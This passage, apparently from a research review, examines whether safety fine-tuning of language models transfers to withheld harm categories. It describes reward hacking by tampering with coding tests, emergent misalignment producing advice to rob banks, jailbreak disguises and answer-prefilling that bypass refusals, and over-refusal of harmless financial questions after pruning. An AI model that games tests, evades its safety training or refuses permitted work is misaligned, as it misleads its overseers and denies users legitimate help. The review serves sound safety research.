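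| Misinformation | 0.77 (0.58–0.94) | 0.86 (0.78–0.93), strict test |
| Mixed (dangerous advice, violence and so on) | 0.93 (0.87–0.99) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |
| Harassment | – | 0.93 (0.87–1.01) |
| Illegal acts | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | – |

Training on illegal acts did at least as much for chemical and biological requests, on average, as training on all the categories. A modest rule could produce this transfer. Making nerve gas and breaking into computers are both crimes, so a model that had learned only "do not help people break the law" would decline both. Misinformation is a better test of a wider principle because much of it is legal. The ratio of the two training effects is lower for misinformation but still high, at 0.86.

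In each column, the strict test has the lowest average. Del Pinal and colleagues chose those pairs to be as far apart in meaning as possible, which may be why less transferred. Stray examples in the training data may also have raised the results for the other categories. Either way, the ratios outside the strict tests probably overstate how much would transfer to a category that is both distant and entirely absent from training.

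### How the ranking of constitutions changed

Among the broad models, the virtue model was the safest overall and the subordinate model the least safe. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model rose from third place to first. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should measure projectability separately, because a code's results on familiar requests may not predict its results on new ones.

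Among the models trained on harassment, the consequentialist one gave harmful answers less often than the virtue one on chemical and biological requests (by 12 percentage points), cybercrime (13) and illegal acts (5), but more often on misinformation (10). The models' overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many requests of each kind HarmBench contains.

The consequentialist model's overall lead was only 3.5 points. That is 2.1 standard errors if all five answers to each prompt were independent, and about one standard error if they always agreed. After training on illegal acts, the four constitutions ranked in the same order as the broad models. The reversal may be real, but it appeared with only one of the two training categories.

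In the strict test on chemical and biological requests, the consequentialist model was the worst of the four broad models but the best of the four narrow ones. On misinformation, the broad consequentialist model was about two points behind the best, and the narrow one was 11 points behind. Its transfer ratio was 0.78 in both tests, but its rank changed because the other models' ratios differed between them. The virtue model's ratio, for example, was 0.60 in one test and 0.89 in the other. Two pairs of categories are too few to show which constitution extends best, or whether any of them does so consistently.

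The study also tested only one small model, Mistral 7B. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models in this size range worse at withheld tasks, so any transfer from safety training is notable. It may have transferred because declining a request is simpler than carrying out a new task. Safety training could transfer more in larger models, but they also tend to have had more of it before the experiment, which makes the effect harder to isolate.

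Other researchers could test more pairs with little compute. Training all the models took a few hours on one A100, a graphics processor common in AI research, and generating all the test answers took another five to ten hours. Del Pinal and colleagues have released their code.

### Training on health and testing elsewhere

Del Pinal and colleagues mostly tested whether models refuse harmful requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether training a model to behave well in one field would improve its behaviour in others, including on tasks where refusing doesn't help.

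They had a language model write realistic conversations, each combining a desirable trait with a subject domain. The fifteen traits include truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, and the twelve domains include health, law, engineering and creative writing. Each conversation has its own grading criteria. In one example, a user drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease asks whether a study the model cited earlier is real. An answer scores well if it withdraws the claim, invents no new citations and offers only claims the user can check.

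These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the other 95%. The researchers also trained a compute-matched baseline, which is a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, but only on the standard mix. Extra training of any kind can change a model's scores. Because the computation was equal, the difference between the two models comes from the replaced 5%, apart from chance variation between runs.

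A model trained on all twelve domains beat the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations. Because some of the tests covered subjects that were also in its training data, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two more models on restricted data.

For one of them, the special 5% contained only health conversations. They tested this model outside health, and it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, as was one decline. The significance figures include the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms when researchers run many tests at once. The paper gives these scores for four of the evaluations, where higher is better:

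| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only model | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No (*p* = 0.27) |

The coding result is the most striking. A model given a programming task with no honest solution can still pass the automatic tests by tampering with them or by writing code that recognises them. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the intended work. A model can't learn how to handle a unit test from a conversation about turmeric. But withdrawing an invented citation and declining to fake a test result both involve refusing to present false work as genuine. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the health-only result "initially surprising" in their blog post about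 the research.

The result on general misalignment is weaker. If the training had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 27% of the time. The baseline's high score left limited room for improvement, but that cannot fully explain the weak result, because the alignment questions had even less room and still improved significantly. The general misalignment evaluation tests for broadly harmful behaviour, so it is one of the places where a general principle should show most clearly.

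The count of 17 improvements out of 19 also needs some care because the evaluations are not independent, since at least three of them measure cheating on code. If they were independent and the training had no effect, 17 or more would improve about once in 2,700 experiments. The error bars also reflect variation across test samples, not across repeated training runs, so differences between runs could have moved several related scores together.

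The other restricted model was trained on beneficial-behaviour data from every domain except health and science. Removing science too makes sense because conversations about biology or clinical trials could easily teach medical habits. This model still did better than the baseline on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that used criteria written by doctors. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the gains as similar to those of the model trained on all twelve domains. However, they count the significant improvements only for the health-only model, not for this one.

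The two runs are more persuasive together than either would be alone. If the health-only model alone had improved, medical conversations might have been unusually good training material. But the health-excluded model shows transfer in the other direction, from other subjects to medicine.

However, both runs restricted only the special 5%. OpenAI says in its blog post that it uses health data at several stages of training, so the health-excluded model had probably already been trained on medical conversations. That shared exposure cannot explain the difference from the baseline, but it means the subject was probably not entirely new to the model. Outside researchers also cannot check all the results, because some of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI.

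### Is there a common trait?

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the training data and the tests may have more in common than their subjects suggest. Truthful medical advice, honest reasoning and fair play on coding tasks could all depend on one tendency towards honesty. They see this overlap more as part of their hypothesis than as a flaw in the test. If a single tendency affects behaviour in many areas, strengthening it in one area should improve the others.

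To look for such a tendency, they compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If the evaluations shared a common cause, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the rest. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This is weak, but outside the range of −0.019 to 0.029 that they got by shuffling the scores at random.

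They also combined all but one of the evaluations into a single score that captured as much of their shared variation as possible, leaving out each evaluation in turn. The score predicted the models' ranking on the missing evaluation with an average correlation of 0.288. This fell to 0.165 when they controlled for the models' general ability, which suggests that the score partly reflected more capable models doing better on most tests. Some shared tendency probably remains, at least among OpenAI's models, but most of the variation in behaviour is specific to each evaluation. A model could hold a general principle of honesty and still need separate training on many kinds of case.

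### Does the reason in the training data matter?

If models learn principles, changing the reason behind the training examples should change what carries over, even when the subject stays the same. Some of the clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad task leads to bad behaviour on unrelated topics. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

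Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, trained models to write computer code with security holes. In a control that *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats as central to the phenomenon, they presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared. Memorising the code cannot explain this, since the code was the same in both cases and the apparent purpose of writing it made the difference.

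Del Pinal and colleagues' models allow a similar comparison for safety training. The training data for all four constitutions used the same 500 harassment prompts, and the answers differed mainly in the reasons they gave. Yet the share of harmful answers on misinformation ranged from 9.3% for the virtue model to 51.9% for the subordinate model. Even counting each prompt only once, that difference is more than five standard errors. Some of the harassment prompts may have involved misinformation, but this overlap alone cannot explain the gap, because all four models trained on the same prompts.

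The difference fits the content of the constitutions. The virtue constitution is the only one of the four with an article devoted to truth, and it also forbids manipulation. The subordinate constitution has the assistant accept the user's guidance as the proper source of practical judgement. A model that had learned these reasons from harassment examples might well decline to write propaganda under the virtue constitution and agree to write it under the subordinate one.

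Other explanations are less favourable to this view. The subordinate answers may simply be gentler, in which case the model would have learned a weaker habit of declining rather than a different reason for declining. The broad subordinate model also did badly on misinformation, even though its training data included that category. Del Pinal and colleagues report only one model for each combination of constitution and training data, so part of the difference may be due to chance. They tested the effect of the constitutions more directly with a questionnaire about ethical beliefs.

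The number of training categories may matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more domains increased broad misbehaviour. If safety training works in the same way, a model trained on harassment alone will transfer less than one trained on five categories and tested on a sixth. The ratios of 0.67 and 0.86 would then be lower than those from an ordinary leave-one-out test.

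The behaviour that transfers also seems to keep some trace of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful actions. Narrow training therefore does not seem to switch a single, general good or bad character on or off. The same paper describes the reason narrow training has such broad effects as still contested.

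Del Pinal and colleagues favour an explanation based on pretraining. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing to imitate many kinds of character, including people who reason from duty or from consequences. On this account, 500 examples about harassment are enough because they mainly affect which character the model adopts. The model may then be acting on a real principle that it learned before safety training.

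## The view that safety training stays tied to its examples

Safety training could also lower harmful-response rates by teaching a model which words and topics to avoid. Such a model would refuse some requests in a withheld category, because harmful requests on different subjects often share alarming vocabulary, but it would still help with harmful requests that sound innocent. The partial transfer that Del Pinal and colleagues found is therefore consistent with a model that has learned surface cues and no principle.

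### Why refusals leave the rule open

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 harassment requests with refusals and 500 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The developer wants the model to refuse when helping would hurt someone. But refusing whenever a request mentions threats, humiliation or revenge is a simpler rule that might fit all 1,000 examples equally well. Training only makes the example answers more likely, and both rules do that. The data therefore underspecify the rule, meaning they leave open which one the model should learn.

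The rules would give different answers on a harmful request without alarming words, such as one for a friendly note telling a former partner that the sender has found her new address. They would also differ on a harmless request that contains such words, such as a novelist's question about a revenge plot. If the training set has few examples of either kind, following the simpler rule adds almost nothing to the training loss. The simpler rule is also probably easier to learn, since a pretrained model can already recognise topics and only has to connect some of them to refusal.

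Short, uniform refusals make safety training more likely to stay tied to its examples. If the answer to every harmful request is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the model learns only which requests to refuse. An answer that explains how a rumour would damage a co-worker's career contains more information, and the model has to use the details of the request to predict it. Del Pinal and colleagues trained on answers like this, so their results may not hold for models trained on bare refusals.

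### Direct refusal and reasoning from guidelines

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, argue that training on direct refusals makes models rely on "superficial shortcuts". They trained two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the same harmful requests with two kinds of example answer. One was a direct refusal, and the other was step-by-step reasoning that ended in a refusal.

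GPT-4o wrote the reasoning from guidelines that instructed it to consider several lines of thought, check its own steps, score their safety from 0 to 1 and base the final answer on the score. Wang and colleagues kept only answers that followed the guidelines and refused. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts so that the trained model would learn to reason this way without them.

They tested the models on plainly worded harmful requests and on four kinds of disguised request designed to get past safety training. An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, gives the rates of harmful answers. The table averages the rates for the four disguises.

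| Model and example answers | Plain, 800 harmful training requests | Plain, 5,000 | Disguised, 800 | Disguised, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, direct refusal | 7.5% | 3.5% | 58% | 61% |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.5% | 0.0% | 24% | 16% |
| 70B, direct refusal | 11.0% | 1.5% | 77% | 69% |
| 70B, reasoning | 4.0% | 0.0% | 33% | 15% |

Training the smaller model on about six times as many direct refusals halved its failures on plain requests but did not reduce its failures on disguised ones. The shortcut argument predicts this, since more examples of the same kind strengthen the cue without pushing the model to rely on anything else. The larger model improved slightly on disguised requests. Both reasoning models did far better, and improved further with more data.

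To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues use a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which they state informally as

*ε*(test) ≤ *ε*(train) + *d* + *λ*

where *ε* is the error rate on each kind of request, *d* is the distance between the two kinds in the model's internal representations, and *λ* is an error that training cannot remove. Refusal training reduces the first term on the right but may leave *d* large. When Wang and colleagues plotted the representations of a refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, while disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless ones. A withheld category could fail in the same way if the model represented requests for disinformation much like ordinary writing tasks. The formula only gives an upper limit, however, so a large distance permits a high error rate without guaranteeing one.

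Another test comes closer to showing that models can use a reason. Wang and colleagues tried an attack that usually succeeded even against the reasoning models, and found that most successful attempts relied on the same kind of deception. They then added a guideline about that deception to the prompt. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B reasoning model and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. For the refusal-trained models, it stayed at 96% for the 8B model and fell only from 94% to 84% for the 70B one. The reasoning models could apply a guideline they had just been given to cases they would otherwise have got wrong, while the refusal-trained models mostly could not.

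The comparison has some weaknesses. The reasoning examples were longer and contained more of GPT-4o's knowledge, so the extra information may have helped as much as the practice in reasoning. Wang and colleagues also used the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to select the reasoning examples and to score the tests, which could slightly favour the reasoning models. Methods other than training on reasons can also work. Two that act directly on a model's internal representations had harmful answer rates of 2% and 4% on the hardest disguise, compared with 26% for a reasoning model with the same starting point.

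More importantly for a held-out split, the disguises changed the form of the requests without adding a new category of harm. The study is good evidence that direct refusals can tie a model to familiar wording, but it does not show how far either kind of training would carry over to a category missing from the data. An experiment could test this by training two narrow models on the same categories, one with bare refusals and one with reasons, and comparing their transfer ratios.

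The training algorithm matters as well as the answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained the same fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model with each of four algorithms on a mixture of general and safety data. They then tested safety on the training collection and on two new ones. Safety held up best under reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. It dropped sharply on the new collections under ORPO, the weakest of the four, which combines imitation of the preferred answers with a term that makes the rejected ones less likely. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO inherits the weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning. The new collections were not withheld categories, but the examples alone cannot explain a gap that varies with the algorithm.

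### Adding a single word

Requests with no alarming words can still lead to harmful answers. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, studied requests that are harmless from an adult but need a careful answer when the user is a child. They tested six models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemma-12B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. In a line added to each prompt, they told the model that the user was a teenager.

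Of the 118 requests, 43 contained a recognisable cue, such as a question about which e-cigarette to buy first. The other 75 were ordinary requests for films and television series. A careful model would answer these but leave out titles with adult ratings. Another language model judged whether each answer was suitable for a teenager.

All six models did worse on the requests without a cue. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable answers to none of the cued requests and 80% of the others, often recommending adult-rated titles. The gap was 54.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48.4 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. Gemini-3-Flash had the smallest gap, 14.7 points, which was the only one that was not statistically significant.

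These gaps are between vaping and films, so the subject may account for some of the difference. Misra and colleagues therefore kept the subject the same and changed one word, replacing "engaging" with "explicit" or "naughty" in a request for TV series. Unsuitable answers became less common in five of the six models, by roughly 15 to 57 points, including 57.3 points for Qwen3.5-27B, mostly because the models refused more often. The change for Claude-Haiku-4.5 was not significant. Unsuitable answers from Gemini-3-Flash rose by 57 to 60 points.

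This suggests that the models relied on particular words, because the user's age, which should determine the recommendations, was the same in both versions. A model that used age to judge whether a series was suitable would have screened its recommendations from the start. Several of the models seem to have adjusted for the user's age only after an alarming word appeared.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the swap also changes the meaning of the request. A teenager who asks for explicit films is asking for something worse than one who asks for engaging films, so a model with a sound principle would also refuse the first more often. The high rate of unsuitable answers before the swap is stronger evidence, since the principle should have prevented those too. A useful control would put the alarming word in a harmless request, such as one for films with an explicit message about friendship.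 Refusal would suggest that the model was reacting to the word rather than judging suitability.

Ignorance is unlikely to explain the unsuitable recommendations from at least one model, Qwen3.5-27B. It was also the main judge, and it marked 80% of its own answers as unsuitable. The model could apply the standard when a prompt drew attention to it, but usually did not when choosing a film.

To find where the changed word had its effect, Misra and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another. They copied the activity at that word's position, in both directions, for 51 pairs of prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the rate of unsuitable answers towards the rate for the prompt the activity came from. The shift disappeared before the middle layers. They take this as a sign of sensitivity to words, because early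 layers mostly handle wording and local meaning.

The patching result is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because a model that reasoned carefully about the whole request could produce the same result. Copying the early activity at a word's position is nearly the same as replacing the word, so it should change the answer whenever the word matters. By the middle layers, the network has usually passed the word's information on to later positions, so patching the original position has little effect.

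Nobody outside the companies knows what safety data these models were trained on, and it may not have included requests for films. The study therefore cannot measure a held-out gap, but it reveals a weakness in many held-out tests. If the prompts in the withheld category sound as alarming as those in training, a model that relies on alarming words will pass.

### Uneven safety across categories

If models learned a general principle from safety training, their safety should be fairly even across categories. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models and measured how much each model's score varied between categories within a test. On the safety alignment tests, which mostly measure whether a model handles harmful requests properly, models scored on average 16.8 points higher in their best category than in their worst. Grok 3, for instance, scored above 90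 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others.

Deniz and colleagues call this "alignment as behavioral overfitting", where overfitting means learning the particulars of the training data at the expense of the general pattern. In their view, training raises refusal rates for the kinds of risk it covers, but models "memorize familiar risk patterns" without understanding why those requests are dangerous.

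The 16.8 points are not a held-out gap, because the training data are mostly secret and a model's worst category may have been as well represented in them as its best. Categories also differ in difficulty. Del Pinal and colleagues' broad subordinate model did almost 14 points worse on misinformation than on chemical and biological requests, even though nothing was withheld from its training.

Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst category scores, because the gap is measured between the two most extreme results. Suppose a model handles exactly 95% of requests safely in every category, and a test has ten categories with 50 prompts each. Sampling error alone would put the best category about 9 points above the worst, on average. The gap would be larger with more categories or fewer prompts in each.

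Safety alignment was also the second most even of the nine areas that Deniz and colleagues measured. The average difference was 47.0 points for resistance to attacks designed to defeat safety training, and models that withstood one style of attack often failed against another. The phrase about overfitting describes these attack results better than the results on harm categories.

Their results on privacy have a similar limitation. Models' privacy scores were weakly related to their scores in most other areas, and GPT-5 scored 21.7 points below GPT-4o on privacy while scoring higher overall. This could mean safety training in other areas does not carry over to privacy. However, one of the privacy tests checks whether a model can reproduce email addresses from a well-known collection of company messages, which depends on what the model memorised in pretraining. Failing that test may have little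 to do with how broadly safety training generalises.

Some direct evidence indicates that models can refuse for reasons specific to a category. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) looks for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to harm. If *g* is a direction of unit length for harmfulness in general and *v* is the direction for one category, removing *v*'s overlap with *g* leaves *v* − (*v*·*g*)*g*. The paper finds that this remainder, which it calls the category residual, can cause refusal, though the strength of the effect varied between the three models tested.

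A model could therefore have a separate route to refusal for each category, and a withheld category might lack one. But the residuals also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. Category-specific signals may feed into a shared judgement about harm, in which case both accounts are partly right.

### New policies for a content classifier

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks closer to a split by category. Their model is a guardrail, a safety classifier that checks requests, answers and records of an AI agent's actions. They trained it on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several formats, and tested it on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. In a further experiment, they added training examples based on the policies in the training portion of one benchmark, PolicyGuardBench.

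The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Benchmark | Before safety training by Pham and colleagues | After it | With added policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 4.26 | 64.78 | 70.26 |
| DynaBench | 56.67 | 74.93 | 75.32 |
| ATBench | 9.83 | 66.40 | 66.54 |

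The added policies raised the score by 5.5 points on the benchmark they came from and by less than half a point on the others. The contrast with DynaBench is especially relevant because DynaBench also requires the classifier to apply policies. Training on one set of policies seems to have taught the classifier those policies and very little about how to follow policies in general.

However, the classifier had less room to improve on DynaBench than on PolicyGuardBench. The best DynaBench score in the comparison was 76.90, from the far larger GPT-5.2, and this was only about two points above the classifier's starting score. On PolicyGuardBench, a specialised classifier scored 87.59, nearly 23 points above the starting score. Even a skill that carried over well might have had little visible effect on DynaBench.

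The second column of the table is also evidence against a simple version of this view. The score on PolicyGuardBench rose by about 60 points before the classifier had trained on any policies. Some of that increase probably came from learning to read long records of agents' actions, a format its original training had not covered. Still, a classifier tied closely to its examples would not have improved so much. Pham and colleagues claim only that the training generalises across formats, not that it extends to new areas of safety.

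### The missing experiment

The most direct support for this view would be an experiment that withheld a harm category from safety fine-tuning and found little or no transfer to it. A brief literature search found no such experiment, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because few researchers run such splits and disappointing results may go unpublished. The closest result is the lowest transfer ratio in Del Pinal and colleagues' strict tests, 0.60, which still means that most of the improvement carried over.

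A related experiment in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also found transfer to a withheld category, privacy. The paper describes a way to keep a model safe when a customer fine-tunes it on data that may contain harmful examples. The method uses reference models, including one deliberately made less safe, to choose which tokens in the customer's data to train on. In the test, the customer's data contained harmful privacy examples, but the harmful data used to make the reference model less safe had none. The fine-tuned model stayed much safer than one trained on the same data without this token selection.

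The filter only had to recognise harmful text in a new category, and a model needs more than that to refuse a request. The comparison also doesn't show how much better the filter would have worked if its reference model had been trained on privacy examples. But if safety signals were strictly tied to their categories, the filter should have failed.

### Other reasons for a large gap

Even a large held-out gap would not prove that safety training stays tied to its examples, because the withheld category may simply be harder. The corrected gap therefore subtracts the broad model's own difference between categories. Methods that cover every category still help some more than others. For example, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that rewarding safe and useful answers, instead of a choice between full help and refusal, brought its largest gains on illicit and sensitive requests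 from users with harmful aims.

A model may also lack the knowledge it needs to apply its principle, such as the chemistry needed to tell a dangerous question about a poison from a homework question. The corrected gap does not remove this problem, because the broad model trains on the withheld category and may learn facts about dangerous chemicals from it as well as when to refuse. The narrow model sees none of those examples, so any knowledge it lacks as a result widens the corrected gap and looks like a failure to generalise. A researcher can check for missing knowledge by asking the source model, separately from the test, whether a full answer to each request could help someone cause serious harm.

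The invented narrow model gave harmful answers to 25 of 100 requests in category B and to 5% of new requests in category A. Suppose the source model fails to identify the danger in 20 of the B requests. If the narrow model gives harmful answers to 18 of those 20 and to 7 of the other 80, its failure rate on the requests whose danger it could identify is about 9%, not far from its rate on A. Most of the gap would then come from requests whose danger it could not identify. If it instead gives harmful answers to 5 of the 20 and 20 of the 80, its failure rate on the requests whose danger it could identify is 25%, which is much stronger evidence that its training stayed tied to category A.

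A model may recognise harm and still produce it. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their model to reason and to score the safety of its own steps, without requiring the final answer to follow from the score. Given one disguised request, this model gave its reasoning a safety score of 0.0, the lowest possible, and then provided the harmful answer. Adding the requirement reduced harmful answers to that type of request from 11.0% to 4.5%. A model that fails on a withheld category may therefore have learned to identify the harm there but not to act on it. In that case, examples that connect the judgement to the answer could help more than examples from the missing category.

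## The view that fine-tuning draws on what pretraining taught

A model may have a usable concept of harm well before safety training, because its pretraining text probably included news reports about harassment, court judgments and arguments about propaganda. On this view, safety training on harassment mainly teaches the model to decline requests that fit that concept. The model then also declines requests for disinformation because the concept already covered them.

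*Elicitation* means fine-tuning that brings out knowledge or dispositions a model already had, rather than teaching new ones. If safety training works this way, a high transfer ratio measures how well a few hundred examples brought out what the model learned in pretraining. The model may still act on a principle, but it would not have learned that principle from the safety data.

Del Pinal and colleagues' source model helped with most misinformation requests, but it may still have been able to recognise the harm. A model fine-tuned only to be helpful would probably help either way, so the source model's harmful-response rate cannot rule out that ability.

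Elicitation would also explain how a model comes to follow a rule about harm when its fine-tuning examples fit a rule about alarming words equally well. Since the examples don't favour either rule, something else must, and pretraining is an obvious candidate.

### Removing the weights behind one kind of harm

If a model uses the same internal mechanism for all categories of harm, damaging the part used for one category should affect the others. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* by pruning safety-trained Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

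They first scored each weight, or single parameter, by how much it helps the model produce harmful answers. For a given prompt and harmful answer, the loss *L* is −log *p*(answer | prompt), which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The score of a weight *W* is *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by approximately minus this score, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score makes the harmful answer less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This came to about 0.0005% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 in a model with eight billion.

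To test across categories, they chose the weights using one category and measured the effect on another. A language model labelled each prompt with every category that applied. To choose weights for malware and test on privacy, for example, they kept only prompts labelled malware but not privacy, which excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. They checked by hand that no privacy prompts remained. They also removed malware prompts from the privacy test set, which came from a different public collection.

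The models normally refuse harmful requests, which would hide any loss of ability to answer them. The researchers therefore bypassed the refusals, for instance by writing the opening words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The categories were adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. Removing weights chosen using prompts from any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. Removing a random set of weights, matched in number and size to a set chosen using all the harmful prompts, had almost no effect.

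Pruning weights chosen using all the harmful prompts could reduce the Llama model's harmfulness score by 97% while lowering its accuracy on trivia questions by no more than ten percentage points. The reduction was only 44% when the prompt included 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complied with malicious requests. The remaining weights therefore retain some of the ability to produce harmful answers.

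These weights produce harmful text, but a held-out category test depends on whether the model recognises harmful requests and declines them. Orgad and colleagues found that pruned models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The weights for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harmful content were largely separate. A shared mechanism for writing harmful answers is therefore only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism for recognising harmful requests.

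The separation does support another part of the elicitation view, that a model's knowledge of harm can stay the same while its response changes. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to give harmful answers. Thirty examples could not have taught the models everything those answers required, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. However, recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the form of harmful instructions without the useful details.

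### What safety training adds

The models in the cross-category test had already been through safety training, which could have created the shared mechanism. Orgad and colleagues did not repeat the test at earlier stages, but they did measure when the weights for harmful answers became separable from those for ordinary abilities. They used OLMo 3, an open model with versions saved at successive stages of training. The figures below are the largest reductions in harmfulness that pruning achieved without losing more than ten points of trivia accuracy. In both columns, the researchers wrote the start of the harmful answer for the model, and in the second they also disabled its refusal mechanism.

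| Stage of training | Reduction | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 47.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – |
| Training on long documents | 77.6% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

The pretrained model already had some separation. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more often, and much of the reduction in harmful answers disappeared once refusal was disabled. Pruning removed most of the underlying ability to give harmful answers only after direct preference optimisation. Orgad and colleagues caution that a more controlled experiment is needed to establish whether preference optimisation caused the change.

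This suggests that fine-tuning does more than attach a response to existing knowledge, as safety training also seems to reorganise the network. Pruning had a side effect consistent with this, raising the Llama model's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice from 2.3% to 70.1%. Models learn to refuse many financial requests, so the shared mechanism may partly reflect which topics safety training covered rather than harm itself.

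However, the table measures how separate the harmful weights are from ordinary abilities, not how far the categories share those weights. A pretrained model could use the same weights for every kind of harm and for much else. Pruning a pretrained version of Mistral 7B, the model that Del Pinal and colleagues used, reduced harmfulness by only 18% within the same limit on lost accuracy. Yet their safety training on harassment carried over to other categories, so transfer does not seem to require a compact set of harm weights in the source model.

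### Shared and category-specific signals

A more direct approach is to look for the model's representation of harm by comparing its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. However, the difference may reflect vocabulary. Even an untrained network with random weights responds differently to different words, so its activity could separate requests about murder from requests about baking.

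*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* reduces this problem by using closely matched pairs. For instance, it pairs a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with a request for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. The study used 100 pairs for each of 11 categories, and another 100 drawn from all the categories to find a general harm direction. Removing each category's overlap with that direction leaves its category residual, the part specific to that kind of harm.

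To test whether a residual encoded a judgement of harm, the researchers added it to each model's activations as it read a harmless instruction, then asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made all three models answer yes much more often. Those for physical harm, privacy and illegal activity had smaller effects, and those for fraud and malware had little or none. The 11 categories ranked in nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

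This suggests that a model represents harm partly through a signal shared across categories and partly through category-specific signals, in proportions that vary by category. Fraud may depend almost entirely on the shared signal, in which case a model could generalise well to withheld fraud requests but less well to withheld hate requests, where a category-specific signal also contributes. The residuals alone are not enough to infer this, because hate may also have a strong shared component, but a leave-one-out split could test it.

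The study also measured judgements of harm separately from refusals. In the Qwen model, the hate residual raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised those judgements by just 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. A model can therefore treat a request as harmful without declining it, and the strength of the link between judgement and refusal may vary between categories. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the study does not show which signals came from pretraining.

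### Characters learned in pretraining

A model may also learn whole characters in pretraining, as Del Pinal and colleagues suggest. To predict the next words of a novel or an online argument, it has to represent the kind of person speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that later training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model has learned to imitate. They present this as a statement of existing ideas and are unsure how complete the account is.

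On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. It favours characters who would give the example's answer to its prompt. By Bayes' rule, the example multiplies the odds of one character over another by the ratio of their probabilities of giving that answer.

Suppose pretraining leaves three candidate characters. One helps with everything, one objects only to harassment, and one objects to all serious harm. If the first would decline a harassment request 10% of the time and the other two 99% of the time, five refusals of harassment requests reduce the odds of the first relative to either of the others by a factor of about 95,000. Even 500 such refusals would leave the relative odds of the other two as they were after pretraining, because both characters predict the refusals equally well.

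Suppose pretraining made the character with general objections nine times as likely as the one that objects only to harassment, and that the first gives harmful answers to 2% of misinformation requests and the second to 90%. The model would mostly behave like the first, with an expected rate of harmful answers of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 11%. If the two characters were equally likely, the rate would be 46%. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian inference, but the example shows how identical safety data could transfer very differently in source models with different pretraining.

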